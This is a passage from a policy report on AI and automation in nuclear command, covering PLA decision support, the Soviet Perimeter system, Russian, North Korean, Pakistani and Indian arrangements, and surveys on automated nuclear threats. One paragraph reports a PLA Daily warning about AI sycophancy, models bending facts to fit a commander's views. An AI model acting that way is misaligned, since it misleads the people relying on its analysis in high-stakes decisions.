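Political control may also distort the data that decision-support software needs. An officer who has watched superiors disappear has good reason to report that their unit is ready for war, whether or not it is. FPRI (2025), an American foreign-policy institute, warned that subordinates who filter bad news could give Xi a false sense of readiness and lead to mistakes over Taiwan like Russia's in Ukraine. Lim adds that if officers feed false reports to AI, the software will repeat their errors and make them appear objective. The Soviet Union had a similar problem in the 1980s with the computer program it used to assess the risk of an American attack.

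More data would not solve this, because software can average out random errors but not errors that all overstate readiness. Suppose that 60 of 100 battalions are ready to fight, and all 60 say so. If one in ten of the other 40 falsely reports that it is ready, headquarters sees 64 ready battalions. If fear leads eight in ten to do so, headquarters sees 92.

Surprise inspections of 20 battalions that had reported themselves ready in the fearful army would find about seven that were not. But the inspectors would need to feel safe reporting this to their own superiors.

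Chinese leaders know about the false reports. At the end of 2025, the Commission issued disciplinary rules that warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". *PLA Daily* writers also know that AI needs good data. Lim found about 340 articles on AI and data quality. The annual number rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, and another 71 appeared in the first half of 2026. Some articles warn that skewed training data could lead a model to direct fire at secondary targets.

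Yet Lim found no article saying that fear of punishment could corrupt the data used by military AI. Lim cannot tell whether writers have missed the connection or cannot publish it because it would implicate Xi's campaign. If they only cannot publish it, officers could still discuss the problem privately, but they would find it hard to write doctrine or design training to deal with it.

This weakness directly affects software that compares readiness reports, supplies and personnel records. It affects software that learns to recognize ships from satellite images or submarines from sonar much less, because frightened officers do not write its main inputs. But an enemy can still deceive the sensors, and developers can exaggerate test results to please their superiors.

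The PLA's AI may therefore become good at finding American ships but remain poor at judging whether China is ready to fight them. For a leader considering war, misjudging China's readiness could be more dangerous than misjudging where the ships are.

Simulations could spread the same distortion. PLA researchers hope AI-enabled simulations will train troops who have never fought and supply data for a future "command brain", according to NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*. The paper describes AI-enabled command as a distant prospect. If officers script an exercise so that their side wins, a model that learns from the results will predict that their side will also win in war.

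Even with accurate data, a model may give commanders answers that match what they already believe. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) describes a *PLA Daily* article of 9 June about AI that alters facts to match a user's biases. The article attributes this partly to human feedback in training. People tend to give higher ratings to answers they agree with, so the model learns to agree. The article warns that in command and intelligence work, such a model could support a decision the commander has already made and ignore the alternatives.

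Sycophancy and fear could reinforce each other. A general who favours an attack might hear from subordinates that the troops are ready, then receive a software-generated plan that assumes the same. The two opinions would appear to confirm each other, although the general's preference had influenced both. An officer worried about punishment might also welcome a machine's recommendation because it would provide someone or something else to blame.

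### When communications fail

AI decision support strengthens the centre only while the centre can communicate with its units. The United States has traditionally tried to disrupt an enemy's command and control, as Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues note, so the PLA has to plan for units that lose contact. Such a unit could wait for orders, let its own officer decide, or let its machines continue under instructions written in advance.

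An officer who waits for orders preserves political control but may lose the battle. Letting the officer decide is mission command, which requires trust that the party has been reluctant to give. Machines can keep fighting without that trust, because headquarters can write their instructions and no local officer has to interpret them. A centralized regime could therefore come to prefer autonomous drones to independent officers, which would be a form of pre-delegation to software instead of a subordinate.

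Drone swarms make the choice more pressing. One request in CSET's study was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. A person who spent ten seconds on each of 80 aircraft would need over 13 minutes to attend to them all. In practice, people would have to set the swarm's task and let software divide it up. Other requests were for AI to move data within satellite constellations and within mixed drone swarms, so that the aircraft could work together.

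Chinese leaders seem more comfortable with autonomy at the front than at headquarters. Sizov reports that in July 2026 Xi called for wider military use of autonomous technology and AI. In 2024, by contrast, the South China Morning Post described an AI "commander" at the PLA's National Defence University that researchers gave supreme authority in computer war games but strictly confined to a laboratory. A repost of that story, Casawi's *World’s First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*, adds that drones and robot dogs were gaining more freedom to move and fire while people kept authority at headquarters.

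Xi has a political reason to accept this division, since a drone that chooses its own target does not threaten his position the way a general might. Any government would also have a military reason to accept it, because an enemy can jam a drone's radio. But a drone that fired on the wrong ship near Taiwan could start a crisis as easily as an officer who exceeded orders, and headquarters could not call it back if its link were down.

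Outsiders will struggle to tell the two uses of AI apart. A swarm under close central control and one that can fight alone may have the same aircraft, radios and software. The difference could be one instruction on whether to return to base, circle and wait, or continue the attack when the signal disappears.

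## The Soviet Perimeter system and Russia today

The Soviet Union, like China, was a one-party state that kept tight central control of its nuclear weapons. Yet it built Perimeter, a backup command system for ordering retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Perimeter automated much more of the launch process than any Chinese system known to outsiders. Former Soviet officials disagree about whether a person still had to approve the launch.

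### A command system that might not survive

In the early 1970s the General Staff, which directed the Soviet armed forces, set out to prevent any unauthorized nuclear launch. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who later headed it, recalled that by the mid-1970s new control systems had made it confident that it could. It then had to make sure that a genuine order would get through. Aleksei Kalashnikov, a senior scientific official in the missile force, calculated that the country could launch only 2% of its missiles after a full-scale American attack. One of the force's research institutes put the figure at 10%.

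Many officers thought such an attack was a real possibility. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), prepared for the Pentagon, contains interviews with former Soviet officials. General Varfolomei Korobushin, formerly responsible for the missile force's control systems, said he had believed into the mid-1980s that the United States was willing and able to strike first. Vitalii Kataev, a defence official in the party's Central Committee, thought the American Pershing II missiles in Europe could only be meant to strike the leadership in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles.

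Officers had also seen their leaders hesitate. At an exercise in 1972, Soviet leaders heard in a briefing that an American attack would kill 80 million citizens. Leonid Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button and wanted to know whether this was "definitely an exercise", according to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009). Even if Brezhnev survived the start of a war, the General Staff could not be sure he would decide quickly.

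The Soviet Union prepared both to launch on warning and to retaliate after losing its leaders. Korobushin said that its missiles could be ready in 60 seconds and that an order from Moscow took 13 seconds to reach every launch site.

China's low alert level and separate storage of warheads explain better than its no-first-use policy why the Soviet Union built such a system and China apparently did not. The Soviet Union also followed a no-first-use policy from the mid-1970s, according to the interviews that Burr and Savranskaya summarize. Perimeter was compatible with that policy because it would act only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

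### How Perimeter worked

Two accounts together give most of the sequence. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair 1993) draws on interviews with Russians who designed and operated the system and with American officials who confirmed key details. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) describes the sensors and the transfer of authority.

1. In a crisis, the General Staff activates the system by sending it part of the launch codes that lower levels normally lack.
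2. Sensors look for radiation, seismic shocks and changes in air pressure that would indicate a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they find one, the system checks whether it still has a communications link to the leadership.
4. Timers run in the bunker, presumably to give surviving leaders a chance to make contact.
5. If the link is dead, the system assumes that the leaders are too, and launch authority passes to officers on duty in a protected bunker.
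6. A buried radio antenna sends the launch order to command rockets as far as 600 miles away. The rockets launch themselves and spend about 30 minutes flying over the missile fields, broadcasting the order.
7. The nuclear missiles that receive it fire without any action by their local crews.

On 13 November 1984, the Soviet armed forces tested the later steps. A simulated war room in Leningrad activated a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing remarkable in them.

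The test is good evidence that the rockets could transmit an order and that a distant missile could respond to it. It is much weaker evidence about the fifth step, because outside observers could not tell from the flights what had happened in the bunker.

### Disagreement over the final decision

Korobushin said in December 1992 that a system called Dead Hand was in place and would launch all the remaining missiles even if every leader and command centre were gone. He said light, radioactivity and pressure would together trigger the command rockets, so "there was no need for anyone to push a button". Asked whether an earthquake could set it off, he replied that the system was switched off and that the authorities would activate it only in a crisis.

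Nine months later, the missile engineer Viktor Surikov gave Hines and colleagues a different account. He said that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger and that two senior officials had approved it. Akhromeev then rejected it, probably after becoming chief of the General Staff in September 1984, and it "was never realized". According to Surikov, Akhromeev acted on the advice of Korobushin, the general who had told the interviewers that the system existed.

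General Andrian Danilevich, an adviser to the chief of the General Staff, said the Soviet Union had explored automatic triggers and stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable. But several other interviewees said an automatic trigger was in service.

The accounts can be reconciled by treating Dead Hand and Perimeter as two designs, as a description posted by Daily Kos (2009) does. In that version, planners drew up a fully automatic system called Dead Hand, decided that leaving the decision to computers was too risky, and created Perimeter by adding a "human firewall" of officers. This fits Surikov and Danilevich, as well as Blair's report that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" while everything else was automatic. But Blair does not say whether the team was free to refuse.

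It does not fit Korobushin's testimony, unless he meant only that no leader or missile crew would have to act. The best-supported conclusion is that the command rockets entered service and that officers stood between the sensors and the launch order. A fully automatic setting may also have existed. People often use the two names interchangeably, which makes the testimony harder to interpret.

### A system to calm Soviet leaders

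Leaders who fear losing the ability to retaliate are under pressure to launch on an unclear warning. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) reports that Perimeter was meant to make waiting safer. The article's sources included Valery Yarynich, a former missile force colonel, and Alexander Zheleznyakov, who said the system was there "to cool down all these hotheads".

The letters from the earlier calculation show how this could work. Let q be the chance that the attack is real and m the chance that waiting leads to a failure to retaliate. If a wrongful launch and a failure to retaliate would be equally bad, and firing at once always succeeds, the leader does better to fire only when

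q > 1 / (1 + m)

Without a backup, m might be 0.9, and the leader should fire if the warning is more than about 53% likely to be real. If the backup cuts m to 0.1, that threshold rises to about 91%. A machine that makes retaliation more certain can therefore make a mistaken war less likely, as long as it does not malfunction.

But Perimeter could deliver only the launch order. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile force, said in an interview translated by Russian Defense Policy that by the time the system acted, Russia could launch only the missiles that had survived the first strike. If few survived, m would stay high, and so would the temptation to fire early. Although Perimeter gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait, Korobushin said the main aim of the wider control system was to be able to launch as soon as it detected an attack.

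The claim about the system's purpose also comes from insiders speaking decades later, who had reason to present the system as a force for peace. But the claim does help explain the secrecy. A doomsday machine cannot deter an enemy who has never heard of it. In Thompson's account, Soviet officials were secretive by habit and feared that the Americans would find a way to disable the system, but they also "built the system to deter themselves". Only the Soviet leaders had to know about the system for it to serve that purpose.

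### Officers or a machine

The seven steps of a decision to fire show how much Perimeter left to people once the General Staff had switched it on.

| Step | Who or what performed it |
|---|---|
| Detect | Sensors |
| Identify | The system, by treating certain signals as a nuclear explosion |
| Assess | The system, by treating a dead link as a dead leadership |
| Propose | Nobody, since the plan was a massive salvo |
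| Authorize | Officers in the bunker, in most accounts |
| Transmit | Radio and command rockets |
| Execute | Missiles, without their crews |

Formally, this is conditional delegation to officers, in Arceneaux's sense that subordinates gain the ability to use the weapons during a crisis. The General Staff gave up no control in peacetime, and the bunker team gained authority only if the machine detected that several further conditions had been met.

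That left the officers to decide with almost no information of their own. Thompson describes a soldier alone underground with a checklist to follow, surrounded by evidence that the country has been destroyed. Asked what he would do there, Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button." His doubt suggests that the human firewall was more than a formality, but that its strength depended on who was on duty.

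Perimeter therefore relied on a machine to judge whether an attack had happened and on a few officers to decide whether to retaliate. If Korobushin was right that nobody had to push a button, it delegated both decisions to the machine. In either case, people had chosen the conditions beforehand and had to turn the system on.

The design fits the vulnerability argument, since Soviet officials feared that the leadership and its communications would not survive. Distrust may help explain why they relied on so few people. Blair writes that the United States prepared for the same danger with "less technical gadgetry but more distribution of launching authority", by allowing senior commanders to order retaliation. The Soviet system could bypass field commanders completely. This difference is what we would expect if distrust mattered, but two countries are too few to prove the point, and Soviet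 engineers may simply have found rockets more reliable than damaged cables.

Perimeter kept authority away from missile crews, but it is less clear that it strengthened political control, because the people at its centre were soldiers. According to Blair, the General Staff activated it, and in 1993 the Russian and American militaries both held all the codes needed for a full nuclear attack, contrary to popular belief about presidential control.

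### The false alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the warning was false and did not report an attack to his superiors. Schwartz and Horowitz write that a report from Petrov could have led the political leadership to order immediate retaliation.

Korobushin's testimony suggests at least one more safeguard. Satellites could detect a launch about 30 minutes before impact, but the missile force did not treat an attack as confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first one landed. Sending the order took 13 seconds and preparing the missiles took 60, which left leaders a little under 13 minutes to decide. That is about four times as long as the Chinese leaders in the earlier example would have if they waited for radar.

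If everyone had followed this rule in 1983, radar would have shown no missiles and the alarm would have ended. But Korobushin was describing a system he had helped to run, and a rule that works in calm conditions might not hold when leaders expect an attack. Documents are of little help because written evidence about Soviet nuclear accidents is almost non-existent, so historians rely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories (Podvig, 2025). Podvig is still fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known.

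Perimeter would probably not have reacted to the 1983 alarm even if it had been on, because it needed signs of nuclear explosions and the alarm was for missiles supposedly still in flight. An automatic launch-on-warning system would not have had that safeguard. The two kinds of automation are easy to confuse, but a system that waits for explosions is much less likely to be set off by a false alarm than one that acts on a satellite image.

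Perimeter could still malfunction, and RAND lists a false indication of attack by the system among three main paths to an accidental nuclear war. The other two are an early-warning false alarm and the escalation of a conventional war near Russia. A false reading in peacetime should have no effect because the system is off. In a crisis it is on, and fighting might already have damaged its links to Moscow, so two of the conditions for launch could be met before any nuclear weapon had exploded.

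### VRYAN and the reports fed into it

Petrov could doubt one alarm, but Soviet leaders also relied on software to judge whether an attack was coming. The 1980s program was called VRYAN, a Russian abbreviation for "surprise nuclear missile attack." Horowitz and colleagues write that intelligence officers fed it reports that matched their leaders' fears.

A computer makes this worse, as an invented example shows. Suppose the chance of an attack is one in 1,000, and the program treats each worrying report as twice as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if one is not. Ten such reports would raise its estimate to about 51%. But if officers would have sent the same ten reports whether or not an attack was coming, the reports contain no information, and the chance is still one in 1,000. The program would still calculate 51%, with no error in its arithmetic, because it has no data showing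 that its sources were all trying to satisfy the same superiors.

It is unclear how much VRYAN contributed to Soviet fears. Kataev told Hines and colleagues that defence officials in the Central Committee saw the early 1980s as "a pre-wartime period" and organized night shifts so that someone was always on duty. Korobushin cited new American missiles and flying command posts as signs of an attack, without mentioning a computer model. Soviet officials were already frightened, and the program made their fear look more objective.

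VRYAN was a decision-support system that did not launch weapons, but it could have influenced the most important human choice in the Perimeter sequence, whether to turn the system on. If a biased estimate had persuaded the General Staff that war was near, people would have activated Perimeter because of that estimate, even while following the proper procedure.

### Russia's system and policy today

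Russia appears to have kept Perimeter, but the system's present condition is uncertain. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending heavily to modernize it and keep it on combat alert. In 2009, Thompson told ABC News that it was still in place but on lower alert (*Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*). These descriptions may differ only because the system can be staffed and ready without being switched on. Yesin later said that it was working and had been improved, while Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it may still be active in some form.

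Vladimir Putin has spoken more about the wider command system than about Perimeter. In November 2020 he urged officials to keep upgrading it, however advanced it already was (The Moscow Times, 2020). Those upgrades could as easily involve better cables and bunkers as AI. There is no public evidence that Russia has put machine learning into Perimeter, and the original system could work with simple rules based on sensor readings and broken communication links.

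Russia's published nuclear doctrine, which Putin revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. It also allows nuclear use after reliable information that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia, which leaves room for launch on warning. The doctrine does not explain how that decision would be made if the president were dead, the situation Perimeter was built for.

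Russia also has not promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, unlike the United States, China, Britain and France, which have done so in various forms. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* describes a "broad but loose consensus" among nuclear states on keeping a human in the loop. Russia might be silent because it wants to preserve an automatic option, or only because it prefers not to discuss its command system.

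A Russian promise to keep a human in the loop might also change very little, because Russia could say that Perimeter already has one if officers in a bunker have to approve the launch. The American definition quoted by the Arms Control Association requires a person to both select and authorize specific targets. Officers who can only release a salvo planned by others would not meet it, because they would authorize the attack without selecting the targets.

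### Automation as a threat

Perimeter was secret and would have acted only after a nuclear attack. A government could instead announce an automatic system and use it to make an aggressive threat more believable. A nuclear threat over a limited prize is hard to believe because carrying it out could destroy the country that made it. A computer would not take that risk into account unless its programmers designed it to.

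Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether such a threat would work on the people it was aimed at. They surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024, and 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) in October 2024. All three surveys described a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Putin publicly threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces.

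In one version, Russia keeps the launch under human control. In the other, Putin announces that AI will launch a weapon automatically if Russian sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence confirm the threat in both versions. Each member of the public read one version. There were too few MPs to divide into groups, so they read both in random order.

| | First public survey | Second public survey | MPs |
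|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% either way |
| Willingness to back down | Higher with automation | No significant difference | 9 points higher with automation |
| Belief that Russia might fire by accident | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

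People given the automated version in the first survey read that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later two surveys because it might have exaggerated the effect. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, their August 2026 article for War on the Rocks, reports an effect on public belief of over 13 points among more than 1,000 citizens, which suggests that the effect persisted without the sentence.

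Oddly, automation made MPs more willing to back down without making them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when nobody could bargain with the machine, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or MPs may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters if the threat was unprecedented. The survey cannot separate these explanations. Reading the two threats side by side may also have encouraged some MPs to treat them differently, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research supporting this design.

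A nine-point change among 117 MPs is a net change of ten or eleven people, on a question about an imaginary war. It does not mean the British government would be nine points more likely to give way. In the first public survey, 42% to 47% of people, depending on the version, still supported crossing Putin's line.

The surveys also left out the difficulty of proving that the machine exists. A government that gained from such a threat would have reason to bluff about having the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz think the claim might be more believable from a country that was losing a war or from an autocracy known to distrust its army. Public announcements, a demonstration or intercepted messages could help too. They argue that even a modest chance that the system is real could concern an enemy.

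The public surveys found little sign that automating a nuclear threat provokes more resistance than an ordinary nuclear threat does. An earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop* (2025), found that automated threats increased support for military spending more than vague threats that did not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with an explicit nuclear threat under human control, automation made no significant difference to that support. A government already prepared to threaten nuclear war would apparently face little extra public hostility for automating the threat.

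Automating the threat would increase Russia's risk of nuclear war. Suppose, generously, that automation raised the chance of winning Estonia by nine percentage points, and that Russia considered nuclear war 100 times as bad as winning Estonia would be good. The threat would be worth making only if automation added less than about a 1 in 1,100 chance of nuclear war. In the survey's scenario, the machine would fire on a report of missiles or strike aircraft, so it would have to distinguish an attack from a routine NATO flight during a war with almost no errors.

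## North Korea, India and Pakistan

North Korea, Pakistan and India all have small nuclear arsenals and face a stronger nuclear-armed rival, but only North Korea has passed a law that provides for automatic retaliation. One man rules North Korea, while the army dominates security policy in Pakistan and elected civilians control the weapons in India. If fear of losing the ability to retaliate mattered far more than politics, all three governments would have similar reasons to automate.

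### North Korea's 2022 law

On 8 September 2022, North Korea's parliament passed a law that gives Kim Jong Un, as head of the State Affairs Commission, the country's top governing body, "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons. If an enemy attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. South Korea and the United States have rehearsed strikes on the North's leaders. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* interprets the clause as a warning that such a strike would not prevent nuclear retaliation.

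"Automatically" could mean by a machine or by officers with standing orders. Lee Sangkyu, a South Korean defence analyst, favours the first interpretation in APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*. Lee thinks reading the clause as pre-delegation goes too far, and expects North Korea to try to build something like the Soviet Perimeter system in the long term, if its technology allows.

38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) argues that Kim would be more likely to prepare an order and give it to commanders if he feared an imminent attack. The law also creates a command organization, whose members Kim appoints, to help him make and carry out the decision, so people would remain involved. But according to the article, these members would probably pass on Kim's order without reconsidering it.

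Standing orders seem more likely than automatic launch, because North Korea's clause would be hard to automate. Perimeter was designed to respond to nuclear explosions, which sensors can recognize. The North Korean clause covers any attack that endangers the command system, including one with conventional missiles. A machine would have to distinguish such an attack from an accident, a power failure or a coup, and Lee acknowledges that the country's early warning is weak. Officers would face the same problem but could at least try to contact someone. There is no public evidence that North Korea has built an automatic launch system.

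### How Kim could keep sole control

A month before North Korea passed its 2022 nuclear weapons law, *North Korean Nuclear Command and Control* (Smith and Bernstein, 2022) set out five ways the country could retaliate if Kim Jong Un could not give orders. Most of the more than 20 specialists interviewed for the paper thought North Korea's statements about nuclear command were still aspirations.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Political risk to Kim | Military weakness |
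|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Kim, through an order prepared in advance | Low | The order is rigid, and everything depends on Kim issuing it |
| Devolution | A named successor | The successor could become a rival | The successor might not retaliate, in order to survive |
| Delegation | Kim decides to use nuclear weapons, and officers choose how | Officers hold usable weapons | Kim might die before deciding |
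| Pre-delegation | Officers, under conditions set in advance | Others appear fit to make the gravest decision | Officers with poor information might fire by mistake |
| Hybrid | Officers for short-range weapons, Kim for long-range ones | Limited to a few elite units | Officers could still misuse short-range weapons |

The automatic arrangement best suits a ruler who wants sole control, because Kim would make the decision himself while he could still communicate. Smith and Bernstein suggest that, to prevent misuse in the meantime, a party body could hold the warheads while the military held the missiles, and Kim could order them joined in a crisis. China has long separated its warheads and missiles in a similar way.

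Kim has good reason to be cautious about giving officers more freedom. He has replaced senior commanders much more often than his father and grandfather did. In June 2026 he dismissed the head of the party's most powerful department after four months, and the party announced a corruption investigation into a senior political officer in the army, according to 38 North's *Consolidating Kim's Rule* (2026).

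But a prepared order works only if officers obey it. After Kim's death, they would have to start or widen a nuclear war for a leader who could no longer punish them for refusing. The risk that they might refuse gives Kim a reason to automate the transmit and execute steps, as the distrust argument predicts. However, a machine that fired whenever it lost contact with him could start a nuclear war because of a broken cable.

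### The 2026 constitution

North Korea wrote its nuclear policy into the constitution in September 2023, as DW's *North Korea enshrines nuclear weapons in constitution* (2023) reported. Article 89 of the latest constitution gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate "authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organization.

The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) calls this North Korea's first mention of delegation in nuclear command. It suggests that Kim may want to show that killing him would not stop retaliation, and to prepare for losing contact with mobile launchers hiding in remote areas during a war.

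38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says the clause probably makes an old arrangement public, because plans to pass on authority had most likely existed for years. But 38 North's 2022 article found nothing in the law to suggest that Kim intended to pass launch authority to a successor, so either the plans were secret or the policy changed.

*Quick Take* also describes the delegated authority as being for a counterstrike. The translated sentence contains no such limit, so Kim could apparently delegate before any attack. Under the clause, he could delegate to the command organization if he saw a crisis coming, and the prepared plan in the 2022 law could cover an attack that came before he had done so.

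The same constitution strengthens Kim's personal power. He can veto laws and dismiss members of parliament, and parliament can no longer remove him. The constitution says only that he "may" delegate, so he is also free never to do so. North Korea published the text in November 2026, and *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) reports that the text confirmed earlier accounts of his authority.

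Andrei Lankov, a historian in Seoul, linked the changes to the American and Israeli strikes that killed much of Iran's leadership in 2026. "Iran was the wake-up call," he said in The News International's *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed*. That link would support the vulnerability argument, but the delegation clause may predate the strikes, because the constitution that South Korea released in May 2026 combined amendments from October 2024, January 2025 and March 2026. The News International also reported a "revised" clause on automatic retaliation, but the words it quoted are nearly identical to those of 2022.

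### North Korea's use of AI and automation

North Korea's known automation is mainly in transmitting orders. In April 2024 it first tested a command system called the "nuclear trigger". Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Threatening the South with a 'Nuclear Trigger'* describes the system as linking a button in Kim's office to tactical nuclear units on three fronts. According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Pledges Nuclear Buildup*, it also lets rocket launchers switch from conventional to nuclear shells.

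In March 2026 a North Korean warship fired six cruise missiles, reportedly using a national control system for strategic weapons (38 North's *North Korea Tests New Theater Launch Platforms* (2026)). The ruling party had recently announced plans for a trial run of an integrated nuclear crisis response system, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Seeks Nuclear Recognition for U.S. Talks*. These systems could help Kim send orders directly to distant units, which would fit the centralization argument, but none of the descriptions mentions AI.

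Kim Jong Un's claims about AI concern the weapons themselves. In February 2026 he said that new rocket launchers, apparently meant for nuclear use, contained "AI technology" (The Star, *North Korea's Kim Jong Un says new military goals to be set*, 2026). At the party congress later that month, he announced plans for AI attack systems and drones, according to Malay Mail (2026). These claims may describe fairly ordinary technology. When Kim praised an earlier rocket system as "self-steered", Janes, a defence information company, concluded that it probably had inertial navigation, which tracks a missile's position from its own movements.

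A growing arsenal could change Kim's calculations. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) gives an estimate of 60 to 100 weapons in July 2026, with enough nuclear material produced each year for another 7 to 18. More weapons in more places would be harder to destroy in a first strike, which weakens the case for automatic retaliation. They would also be harder for one man to direct, especially if he wants to fight a limited nuclear war, for which an order to fire everything at preset targets is useless.

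### Pakistan's generals and short-range missiles

The prime minister chairs Pakistan's National Command Authority, which decides on nuclear use. The army has more influence than this suggests, because officers run the Strategic Plans Division, which manages the weapons. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 also created a National Strategic Command, whose commander must come from the army. The prime minister appoints this officer on the army chief's recommendation.

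Pakistan has never pledged no first use, because it relies on nuclear weapons to deter India's larger conventional forces. Its Nasr missile, with a range of about 60 to 70 km, is meant to stop an Indian armoured advance. Launchers with such a short range would have to operate near the fighting, where they could lose contact with headquarters or be captured. A commander with authority to fire early could keep the missiles from being lost but might also start a nuclear war.

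Pakistani officials say the National Command Authority keeps central control of all nuclear weapons, including the Nasr missile. The idea that field commanders would receive launch authority in a war is an inference from Nasr's range and purpose. Pakistan's leaders might hesitate to grant that authority because the risk of misuse grows with the number of units that hold it. In a hypothetical case where 20 units each had an independent 1% chance of misusing it, the chance of at least one unauthorized launch would be about 18%.

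Pakistan's army has less reason than Kim to prefer machines to officers out of distrust, because it would be delegating to its own people. Fear of a first strike could therefore lead Pakistan to pre-delegate authority to officers without using any AI. Civilian leaders might distrust the generals, but they have little power to replace them with machines. There is no public evidence that Pakistan uses AI in its nuclear command. Its weak early warning, which Lee also notes, would make an automatic response to an incoming attack unreliable.

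In March 2022, India mistakenly fired a BrahMos cruise missile that spent less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace before crashing. Pakistan tracked it and did not retaliate. A rule to retaliate against any missile entering the country would have turned the mistake into a conflict. India at first blamed a technical malfunction, then dismissed three officers for failing to follow procedures. The missile was alone and carried no warhead, so the case is little evidence of how either side would interpret a larger attack.

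### Automation in the May 2025 conflict

India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Over four days, both countries used large numbers of drones. India said Pakistan sent 300 to 400 of them in one night. Pakistan said it had shot down Indian Harops, which are Israeli-made loitering munitions that can search for a target before diving onto it.

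The clearest evidence of automation comes from India's air defences. The defence ministry described Akashteer, a system that combines radar data and shares it with army units, as "fully automated". The phrase refers to detecting and reporting aircraft, and is not proof that the system fired without human approval. The army had earlier said that speed was needed because a supersonic aircraft can travel about 18 km in the minute an operator might spend entering data by hand.

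The army also said Akashteer would give front-line units more authority to engage hostile aircraft, with safeguards against hitting friendly ones. Here, better central information supported more local discretion, contrary to the centralization argument. But air defence is easy to delegate because decisions must be made quickly and the weapons are defensive, so India may treat nuclear weapons differently.

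In September 2025 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the UN Security Council that one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another for the first time. The claim is hard to verify because a Harop loitering munition can attack with an operator guiding it or with much more autonomy, and observers cannot tell from the wreckage which mode its crew chose. Asif also had a diplomatic reason to emphasize autonomy, since Pakistan has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons since 2013. A ban would limit the advantage of India, its richer rival, as well as reduce the danger of accidents.

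The conflict also gave Pakistan more reason to fear for its nuclear command, because on 10 May India struck Nur Khan air base, close to the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, but the defence minister then said no meeting had taken place. In August Pakistan announced a separate army rocket force for conventional missiles. If the force works as intended, leaders will have another way to respond before they consider nuclear weapons.

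### India's civilians and sealed missiles

India's government published a summary of its nuclear doctrine in January 2003. Only the civilian leadership can authorize nuclear retaliation, through a Political Council chaired by the prime minister. The doctrine includes a no-first-use pledge, with an exception for a major biological or chemical attack on India or its forces. In 2019 the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said that India had kept to the pledge but that future policy would depend on circumstances.

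For years India reinforced civilian control by keeping its nuclear warheads apart from their delivery systems. Civilian agencies held the nuclear components, while the armed forces held the missiles and aircraft, so the military could not use the weapons without the agencies' help. No machine could have launched a nuclear attack on its own during peacetime.

India's newer Agni missiles weaken that safeguard because their sealed canisters allow crews to attach the warheads in advance. The canisters also protect the missiles during storage and transport and shorten the preparation for launch. As with China's canisters, outsiders cannot see whether the missiles inside carry warheads.

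Submarines are a clearer break with the old practice. In November 2018 India announced that its submarine *Arihant* had completed its first deterrence patrol. Like a Chinese submarine, it must carry complete weapons to be able to retaliate, so India would have to rely on other safeguards, such as coded locks or requiring several people to act together.

Canisters could also help India launch on warning, before an attack lands, though the case for doing so depends on the attacker. A missile from Pakistan could reach Delhi in well under ten minutes, leaving leaders almost no time for a considered decision. Missiles from much of China would take longer. India has no known satellites for detecting missile launches, so its leaders would have to rely mainly on radar. India's posture shows an interest in faster retaliation, but it does not establish that India has decided to launch on warning.

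India's plans for AI in this system are unclear. Saalman finds that a 2018 defence ministry report listed nuclear warfare as one area for AI but gave no specifics. Later official statements mostly concern uncrewed vehicles for border security and conventional war. Technical and industry reports suggest that India uses AI in producing nuclear-capable Agni missiles and in managing equipment on its next generation of warships, including nuclear vessels. Neither use gives AI a role in launch decisions.

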